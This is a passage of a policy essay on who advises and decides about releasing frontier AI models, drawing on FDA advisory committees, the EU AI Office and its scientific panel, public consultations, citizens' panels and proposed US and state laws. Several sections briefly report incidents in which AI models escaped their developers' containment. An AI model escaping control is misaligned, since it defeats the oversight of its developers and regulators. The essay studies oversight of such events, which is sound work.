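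This is partly because committees vote yes more often, which gives the FDA more favourable votes to reject. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports the earlier results as rates, which are much closer. The FDA was stricter after 23 per cent of favourable votes and more lenient after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones.

The rest is mostly due to how long the researchers tracked approvals. Zhang and colleagues followed each vote for one year, while Daval and colleagues continued until late 2022. After one year, the FDA had approved 8 of the 66 new drugs with a no vote. By late 2022, it had approved 20 of 60, excluding drugs that got a second vote. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. A company can finish another trial in 700 days, so a late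 approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the no vote.

FDA advisers voted eight to five to delay approval of the cancer drug selinexor until a trial had finished, but the FDA approved it without waiting. Advisers also wanted to defer a new use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, until trial results arrived. The FDA waited for those results, then approved the new use without asking the advisers about them.

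The FDA rarely goes back to its advisers after they have voted. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes, all on new drugs. The committee switched from no to yes in six of them, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. In 2021 the agency's vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised one without reconvening them. A review of research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, infers that the FDA avoids its committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That may be right, but the motive can't be established from the counts. Officials might have thought the new evidence was clear, or wanted to save time.

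High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers changed anything either. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to get the answer it wants. The second possibility can be partly tested because the FDA adds temporary members to its committees for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which half of the voters were temporary. If officials chose temporary members for their opinions, those members should have agreed with the agency more often than permanent ones did. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's decision 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

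The clearest change is that the FDA asks for advice less often. Committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 per cent to 6 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Daval and colleagues doubt that the pandemic explains much of this, since the agency could hold meetings online. Meetings take a lot of work to prepare, and the FDA may have become choosier about which drugs need one. The 88 per cent covers only the decisions on which the FDA asked for advice. A chief executive could likewise follow all the advice she received without consulting outsiders on nearly any of her company's releases.

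### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA seldom approves a product soon after an advisory committee clearly votes against it. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a consultancy's finding that the agency approved products despite a negative vote six times from 2017 to 2022. The best-known case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm.

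Ten of the eleven committee members voted against the drug, and the FDA approved it in June 2021. Several members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, told the New York Times that it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, as the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* recounts. (Kesselheim is also one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, though its counts come from public records that anyone can check.)

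The committee had met in November 2020 to consider whether Biogen's trials showed that aducanumab slowed patients' decline. One trial suggested a small benefit and a nearly identical one did not. The FDA then approved the drug by a different route, called accelerated approval, which requires only an indirect sign that a drug is likely to help. Here, the sign was that aducanumab cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. The approval therefore depended on whether clearing amyloid was good enough, which the agency had not asked the committee to vote on.

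FDA officials did publish their reasoning and acknowledge that the committee disagreed. But the advisers first saw the argument about amyloid after the decision had been made, when it was too late to answer it. If the FDA had reconvened them for a day, they might have voted no again, and the officials could still have approved the drug, but they would have had to respond to the advisers' best objections.

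The committee's published vote may have mattered later. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling it. Medicare's officials did their own review, so it is hard to say how much the vote influenced them, but critics could at least point to a public record of the experts' views.

### The EU's AI Office and its advisers

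The European Union's AI Act separates advice from decision. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and three other bodies advise. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The office also has stronger options, from evaluating a model to removing it from the market and fining the company.

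| Body | Members | Powers over general-purpose AI | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Enforces the rules for the Commission | Examining incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advises, and must hear of action on an alert in advance | Has met ten times and will now elect its chair |
| Scientific panel | 60 experts | Can issue alerts and ask for companies' documents | Appointed in June, and already advising on enforcement |
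| Advisory forum | 174 appointed members and five permanent institutions | Gives general advice | Adopted its rules and elected co-chairs in November |

The AI Board is the most established of the three. At its November meeting, members discussed recent incidents and heard from the leaders of the other two bodies, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Its members represent governments, so a member state worried about its water supply could use the Board to press the Commission to act, though the Board can't order it to.

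The scientific panel is closer to an FDA committee. Most of the members listed by the European Commission work in universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the panel. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Unlike FDA committees, the panel can start work without waiting for the regulator to ask. If some of its members suspected that the water-utility model could be used against European utilities, they could begin preparing a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If they needed the company's test results for one of the panel's tasks, a third of the panel could back a request for the Commission to demand them. The AI Office could refuse, but it would have to give reasons. To issue the alert, they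 would need a majority of all members, or 31 of the 60.

The Commission can choose whether to act on an alert from the panel. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, it "may exercise" its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board. Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to take any measures, and it closes the alert if it decides not to. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks start. The regulation requires reasons when the office turns down a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. This is odd, because an alert is the most serious advice the panel can give.

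The panel's secretariat also does not have to publish everything. It must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The last exception could be broad. The regulation does not mention alerts separately, so if the office closed one about the water-utility model, the public might never hear of it.

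The panel also depends on the office it advises. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement for its own rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the members and picks the chair on the panel's recommendation. It pays members for tasks the AI Office requested, so experts who draft an alert on their own initiative may not be paid. None of this shows that the panel will be timid. Its members have other jobs and reputations to protect, and many have criticised AI companies in public.

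The panel's late start has mattered more so far. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year from August 2025, before its own enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was nobody to raise an alert for ten of those twelve months.

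Since then the panel has been busier. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. It could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The panel's questions are useful advice on a live case, though outsiders can't tell which of them the office would have asked anyway.

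The advisory forum is much larger and further from any decision about a particular model. It brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards organisations. At its November meeting, the AI Office presented topics it wanted advice on, and members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One co-chair represents the forum's commercial members and the other represents the rest.

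The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat on the forum, worries that the Commission will treat it as "box-ticking". ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 organisations registered as non-profits among the 174 appointed members. It also says the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the forum missed the work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI. The low share of non-profits would matter more if the forum decided by vote. But the delay is a serious failure, because the forum can't influence guidelines that officials wrote before it existed.

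### Who wrote the code of practice

The EU had already consulted on a larger scale. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission wanted a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to comply. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts and attend plenary sessions and workshops. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

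The participants therefore gave advice, the 13 experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the Board decided whether to accept it. This is a sensible way to use 1,000 people, who could hardly have agreed on a text themselves. But it gives the drafters a lot of influence, and anyone who can speak to them privately has an advantage over people in a crowded workshop.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said this had happened. Their report, based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews reported in April 2025. The report named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with privileged access. It described civil society groups as often limited to reacting with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused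 of undue influence over EU AI Code*. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made a similar accusation in June, when the drafting was nearly finished.

A second complaint concerned consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners said these firms had conflicts of interest and that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter. They took it to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate and criticise the Commission but cannot overrule it.

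Some extra contact with developers was reasonable because only a few companies would have to follow the strictest part of the code, and they knew things about testing their models that the drafters needed to learn. Access also doesn't show how much the companies got. Meta, one of the firms named in the report, refused to sign the finished code, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted. But the code could still have become weaker, which was the campaigners' main complaint. A public record of who had asked for each important change, and why the drafters accepted it, would have let outsiders check what the companies got.

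Dividing the work this way also lets each party blame the other. If a weak clause in the code let a dangerous model through, the Commission could say independent experts wrote it, and the experts could say the Commission approved it.

### Ignoring advisers and hiding behind them

Advice can influence a decision even when the advisers have no power, though some critics regard such advice as decoration. The FDA's record is good evidence of this, since its decisions followed committee votes far more often than chance would produce, even if some advisers were only predicting what the agency would decide. However, the FDA has reasons to listen that an AI company may not have. It holds the meetings in public and cites favourable votes to support its own credibility, as it did when it authorised COVID-19 vaccines for children, so its officials have something to lose when they overrule a committee.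 Axon listened much less to its ethics board when it wanted to announce drones.

A duty to respond can discourage a decider from ignoring advice where little else does, because it makes ignoring the advice visible and somewhat embarrassing. If the outside testers had concluded that the simulated utility was realistic, the chief executive would have to explain in public why she thought it was too easy. Her reviewers could compare the explanation with the test results, and later with what the model did. She could still release the model, and the duty's influence on her would depend largely on how much she cared about her reputation. The FDA approved aducanumab over an almost unanimous objection and gave its reasons.

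The duty is weaker still when nobody asks for advice. Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to send any drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or else to summarise its reasons for not doing so. The agency's use of committees fell steeply anyway. A short explanation in an approval letter is evidently less work for officials than a public meeting. A company serious about advice would need a rule that removed this choice. For example, every model that gets past a set stage of a simulated attack could go to the advisers automatically. Letting advisers act without being asked, as the EU does, would also help, especially if the AI Office had to explain why it closed an alert.

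A decider can also follow the advice and then blame the advisers. Suppose nine of eleven outside experts recommend releasing the water-utility model, the chief executive agrees, and an attack follows. She can say that she listened to the experts. The duty to respond makes this problem worse if she has to give reasons only when she departs from the advice. If she privately doubted the recommendation, she would have to write down her doubts and defend them publicly to block the release, but she could approve it just by citing the vote.

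She should therefore have to give her own reasons whether or not she follows the advice. This works better if the company asks its advisers to estimate the risk rather than say whether to release the model. If they say whether to release it, they have in effect made her decision and left her little to explain. If they estimate a 5 per cent chance that the model would succeed in an attack on a real utility, she still has to say why that chance is acceptable. The advisers should be responsible for the estimate, which is easier if they sign it, and she should be responsible for accepting the risk.

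This argument depends on the incentives of people in her position. The FDA studies measured how often officials followed advice, but not whether following it protected them from blame, so they don't show how well the remedy would work.

A particular person also has to be responsible for the reasons. The EU's rules name the decider only as "the Commission" or "the AI Office", so if the office closed an alert and an attack followed, the public would know which institution to blame but not which official. The obvious person to question would be Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. The European Parliament can summon her to explain, but it can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, and it is unlikely to remove every commissioner over one AI model.

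## Does consulting the public change what is decided?

In early 2024 the US government asked the public what it should do about AI models whose weights anyone can download. It received 326 replies, about one for every million Americans. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared this consultation with one in Colombia and one in Australia, following each from the invitation to the government's response.

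| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with downloadable weights | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Responsible AI |
| Open for | Five weeks | Eight days | Two months |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Next government document | A report about four months later | The final roadmap six days later | An interim response five months later |

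The main problem is that the people who replied had chosen themselves, and many already followed AI policy closely. Their small number matters less, since a well-chosen sample of a thousand people can show what a country thinks to within about three percentage points. The American agency announced its call at Washington think tanks and in the official gazette, then asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before comments opened but did not link to it from the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

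Australia made more effort to consult the public. Its roundtables and online town hall had 549 participants in total, though the government did not say who they were. During the consultation, an inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an algorithm to reclaim welfare payments. The report may have made people more eager to comment.

The comments had no clear effect in two of the three countries. A senior American official said that the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. The agency's report advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being. This matched the view of the anonymous commenters, who had strongly favoured open models, but outsiders can't tell whether their comments influenced the advice. Colombia's ministry said that comments had improved its roadmap, yet the final version kept the draft's structure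 and content, with no changes marked.

Australia came closest to meeting a duty to respond. Its interim response set out what people had asked for and what the government would do about it. For example, some submissions had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia. Still, officials may have wanted an expert group anyway, so a change they had opposed before reading the comments would be better evidence of influence.

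Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in which only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

AI companies have run more careful exercises, though about how models should behave rather than whether to release them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. A survey company recruited people to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

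Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic proposals, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each proposal's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a rule with 95 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other was included, with a score of 0.76, while a rule with 100 per cent and 70 per cent support was excluded, with a score of 0.70.

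A rule therefore needed support from both groups to be included. This protects the smaller group from the larger one, and works well for rules such as "be honest" that nearly everyone likes. It would work less well for deciding how much risk to a town's water supply is acceptable, where people disagree and the company still has to act.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and was about as good as the other model at language and mathematics. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was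 real, while the other model declined to answer.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model, because nothing else differed between the two models, although the researchers could not directly measure how closely each one followed its constitution. But the public's model was an experiment. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added only one principle from the exercise to its product's constitution, on understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were ones it had published in 2023.

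In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not mention a new public survey. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy. Experts may be better than a survey at finding contradictions in a long philosophical text, but Anthropic chose these experts itself.

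### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI also consulted about a thousand people, this time in 19 countries, for *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant read five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

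Some of the 80 per cent agreement may come from the ranking model's training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its wording on political content. Participants had supported allowing erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI put off a decision on erotica and refused to allow the tailored political content.

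OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants. They judged one answer at a time, so they could not easily consider what would happen if someone used the model to send millions of tailored political messages. But OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, so they had no chance to answer this argument or to say whether the company had understood them. The public also has the least influence over the most important rules, because OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec.

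The survey followed earlier pilots, also with about 1,000 people, that had informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in this kind of public feedback.

Neither company asked participants whether to release a model, and no exercise of this kind appears to have governed a release. The Claude 3 document's section on release decisions describes testing, gradual rollout and the company's scaling policy, but no public input. The American participants could hardly have raised the subject themselves, because Huang and colleagues removed proposals that Anthropic could not carry out by changing the constitution, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. A proposal such as "do not release this model until it is safe" would have failed the same test.

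### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' panel gives a smaller group much more time. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, adjusted so that the panel matches the population by age, sex, region and often education. The members spend several days hearing from experts and arguing with one another before making recommendations.

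The second lottery can correct only for traits the organisers measure. If people who distrust technology companies tend to ignore the invitation, the panel will trust those companies more than the public does, even if its mix of ages matches the public's.

An open call for comments is a good way to find facts that officials have missed, because anyone can answer it. If the simulated water utility lacked a safety valve that real ones have, a single letter from a pump engineer could change the assessment. But the number of letters is a poor guide to how many people hold a view. A panel chosen by lot is a better guide, because campaigners can't get extra seats by writing more letters.

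Some bodies instead reserve seats for organised groups, as the EU's advisory forum does. These groups can pay staff to follow a technical subject for years, and their delegates can speak for a membership. But people who belong to no organisation go unheard. A panel chosen by lot can include them, though in Pitkin's terms its members only resemble the public, which has not authorised them. They also disperse once the panel ends, so they are hard to hold to account for bad advice.

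OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 panels chosen by lot in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 members. Of the 148 most recent, 41 per cent dealt with the environment. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation and new democratic institutions* recommends such panels for dilemmas about values, complex trade-offs and long-term problems. How much risk to accept for a useful model fits that description, but the water-utility company has only weeks before a competitor releases a similar model. A panel could instead set the company's risk limit in advance.

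### What governments do with a panel's advice

Governments seem to carry out a good deal of what panels recommend, but the evidence is patchy. The OECD's 2020 review had implementation data for only 55 panels. In about three quarters of those, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Authorities probably keep better records of their successes, so the true rate may be lower. Like the Oversight Board's figure for Meta, the OECD's figure gives minor and major recommendations equal weight. The OECD says that the impact of public participation needs more research.

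Supporters can point to impressive individual cases. *2025 review*, an article on a German website that promotes citizens' assemblies, reports that the Bavarian municipality of Kircheseeon plans to carry out almost all of its panel's 73 recommendations. In Ireland, a panel of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. Campaigners had sought legalisation for decades, but the panel probably made it easier for politicians to take up a question that many had avoided.

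A government can retreat from a promise to a citizens' panel, as France's did. President Emmanuel Macron told 150 citizens chosen by lot that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". They made 149, and he rejected three immediately. The government and parliament then weakened several others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

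*Cherry-picking participation* (Joan Font and colleagues, 2018) follows 571 proposals from various kinds of public participation in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were more likely to be implemented if they were cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support inside the local government. High implementation rates can therefore overstate the public's influence. A panel's recommendation to delay the water-utility model would be expensive to follow and would challenge the company's plans.

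A voting rule can also block a panel's recommendation. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new electoral system. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had set the threshold for approval at 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

Governments can avoid some of these problems by committing themselves beforehand. In a participatory budget, residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, and the OECD describes a "decisive" version in which the government promises to carry out the result. Font and colleagues found that participatory budgets led to more implementation than other kinds of participation. But a government also limits its risk by choosing how much money to put in, much as Meta did by letting the Oversight Board overrule it only on individual posts.

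### Participation without power

Some critics think that consulting people without giving them any power is worse than not consulting them, because an organisation can then claim public support for something it had already decided. Calls for more representative AI governance often assume that participation will shift power. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed guidance from 29 organisations and found that 26 expected participation to give affected people more say.

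Companies seem to consult the public rarely about their AI systems. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Only 4 per cent had involved the general public, although 28 per cent said their system affected it. Those who consulted outsiders mostly wanted to learn what users and customers needed. Just 11 per cent said they wanted to give affected people a say.

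Companies also tended to consult late, commonly by showing outsiders a prototype when interface details could still change but the product's purpose could not. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system was for. One described pressure from managers to "try and get the answers that we want".

Most of the people surveyed came from a paid research platform and worked in many industries, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. They do suggest why a company might consult its customers about the water-utility model and never think of the townspeople. Only the customers can put pressure on the company by taking their money elsewhere.

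Public bodies have less excuse for overlooking objections, since they are supposed to serve everyone. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about AI and surveillance in three American places. They argue that agencies record whatever fits their forms, such as the number of meetings or comments on a feature, but lose objections to having the system at all. They call this the "legibility trap".

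Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score families when someone reports possible child abuse. The county said community engagement was a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Its evaluation lists officials, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among those consulted. None of the documents list the families the algorithm scores as participants. Some may have attended without being listed, but if so, the county has no record of their views.

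The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Opponents, including the activist Tawana Petty, who called the technology racially biased, testified at council hearings in 2020. The council still renewed the contract. A year later it passed a law that required a hearing and a vote before the city bought new surveillance technology, but the law made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define.

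Pandey and Saxena treat the 2020 vote as a case of officials absorbing an objection without responding to it. But one councillor explained that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool, so the opponents may simply have lost to elected representatives who heard them and disagreed. The exception in the later law is stronger evidence for the critics, because it lets the police avoid the vote that campaigners had secured.

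Oakland, California, gave its advisers more protection. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Campaigners can therefore sue if the city skips a step, and they have done so, alleging that officials withheld documents the commission had asked for. But the commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, so checking the police is about as hard for it as checking a frontier model is for OpenAI's part-time committee.

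Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a partial escape from the trap, but say the trap reappeared there as a struggle to make officials obey the law. This makes their theory hard to disprove, because they can count both the failures and the exception as evidence for it. The practical difference is still considerable, because a resident of Oakland who thinks the city ignored its advisers has grounds for a legal complaint, while a resident of Allegheny County has little more than a record of meetings.

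### Accepting an unwelcome decision

Supporters of representative bodies reply that people will accept a decision more readily if those who made it resemble the public. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo (2019) tested a version of this in *All Male Panels?*. They asked Americans about imaginary committees of legislators that were either all male or half female. Respondents trusted the mixed committees more and thought they made decisions more fairly. Including women also made respondents more willing to accept the legitimacy of decisions against women's interests, such as weaker penalties for sexual harassment.

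This supports both sides of the argument. A mixed committee may deserve more trust, because the women on it can object and vote. But the experiment shows that their presence can make a decision look better to the public even when it goes against women. There was some evidence that this effect was stronger among men than among women.

People probably won't accept a result they hate just because the board that chose it resembles them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported many experiments in which people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the authorities had reached it. If the water-utility model were released and an attack followed, few people in the town would be consoled by the presence of a nurse on the board.

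Consulting a citizens' panel may reduce political support if the authorities then reject its advice. For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) described different political decisions to 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was highest when the government had consulted a panel and adopted its recommendations, lower when politicians had decided in the usual way, and lowest when the government had consulted a panel but not adopted its recommendations.

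These experiments were about governments, and people may judge a company differently. But if the same pattern held, a company that convened a panel of residents and then released the model against their advice would end up less trusted than if it had never asked. This would happen only if people found out what the panel had recommended. A company that expected the panel to advise against release would have a reason to keep the advice private, or to ask the residents about something else.

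## Which oversight designs are proposed for frontier models, and who would answer under each?

In 2026 four groups published open letters asking for stronger oversight of AI: employees of the leading companies, independent evaluators, think-tank researchers, and a group of academics and campaigners based mostly outside the West. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, found that all four wanted independent oversight, although few people had signed more than one letter. (Pielemeier's organisation helps to lead the project behind the fourth letter.) But supporters of independent oversight can still disagree about who should be able to stop a release and who should judge that person afterwards.

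### A government that can stop training

In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a government agency to oversee the models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for a defined set of dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would publish the results and answer to an agency that could act on them. In its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophe.

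In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's. The government could also block risky training before it produced a model that could be stolen or used inside the company. His main reason is that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

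The plan would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days, according to Reuters, as cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Some gap is understandable, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, but it means that Anthropic has not yet tried the rule it wants Congress to impose.

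Under such a law, an agency would have to answer for the training runs it allowed or blocked. Congress could give companies a published test and a workable appeal, which Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. Staffing may be the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would require the government's testing unit to evaluate models before release. The unit could not block a model, and developers could release one if the unit missed its deadline. Such a requirement would have little force unless the unit could keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggested that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

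David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already employs the specialists the rules would require, while a newcomer would have to hire them. However, Anthropic's June framework uses revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers, which should spare most small ones. The speed limit could help or hurt Anthropic, because a limit on only the most capable models would let others catch up with the leader, while an equal limit on everyone would help the leader stay ahead. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the plan to cost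 the company much.

Other critics want regulation but don't want Amodei to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and objected to giving its chief executive so much power. Amodei concedes part of this. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei's interests are a good reason for someone else to write the thresholds, though they don't make his plan wrong.

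The plan may not become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton thinks the Democrats could pass a bill after they take control of Congress in January, though the White House might resist it.

### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the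 start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California build up outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

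Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company, co-wrote the report. Another co-writer has since joined California's emergency-services office, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before changing jobs, so the moves are not evidence of bias. They do show that few people understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it, and that those people often move between overseeing AI companies and working for them.

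Under these laws, the company that built the water-utility model would answer mainly for whether it followed its own published rules. An Illinois auditor could check this, but an annual audit might come many months after the release. An alarming test result is not necessarily a reportable incident, and even real incidents may fall outside the rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions recent assessments that state laws may be poorly equipped for events like the July escape of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI did report to the EU's AI Office. The duties to publish, report and submit to audits give outsiders much better information but leave the release decision with the company.

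### Members from around the world

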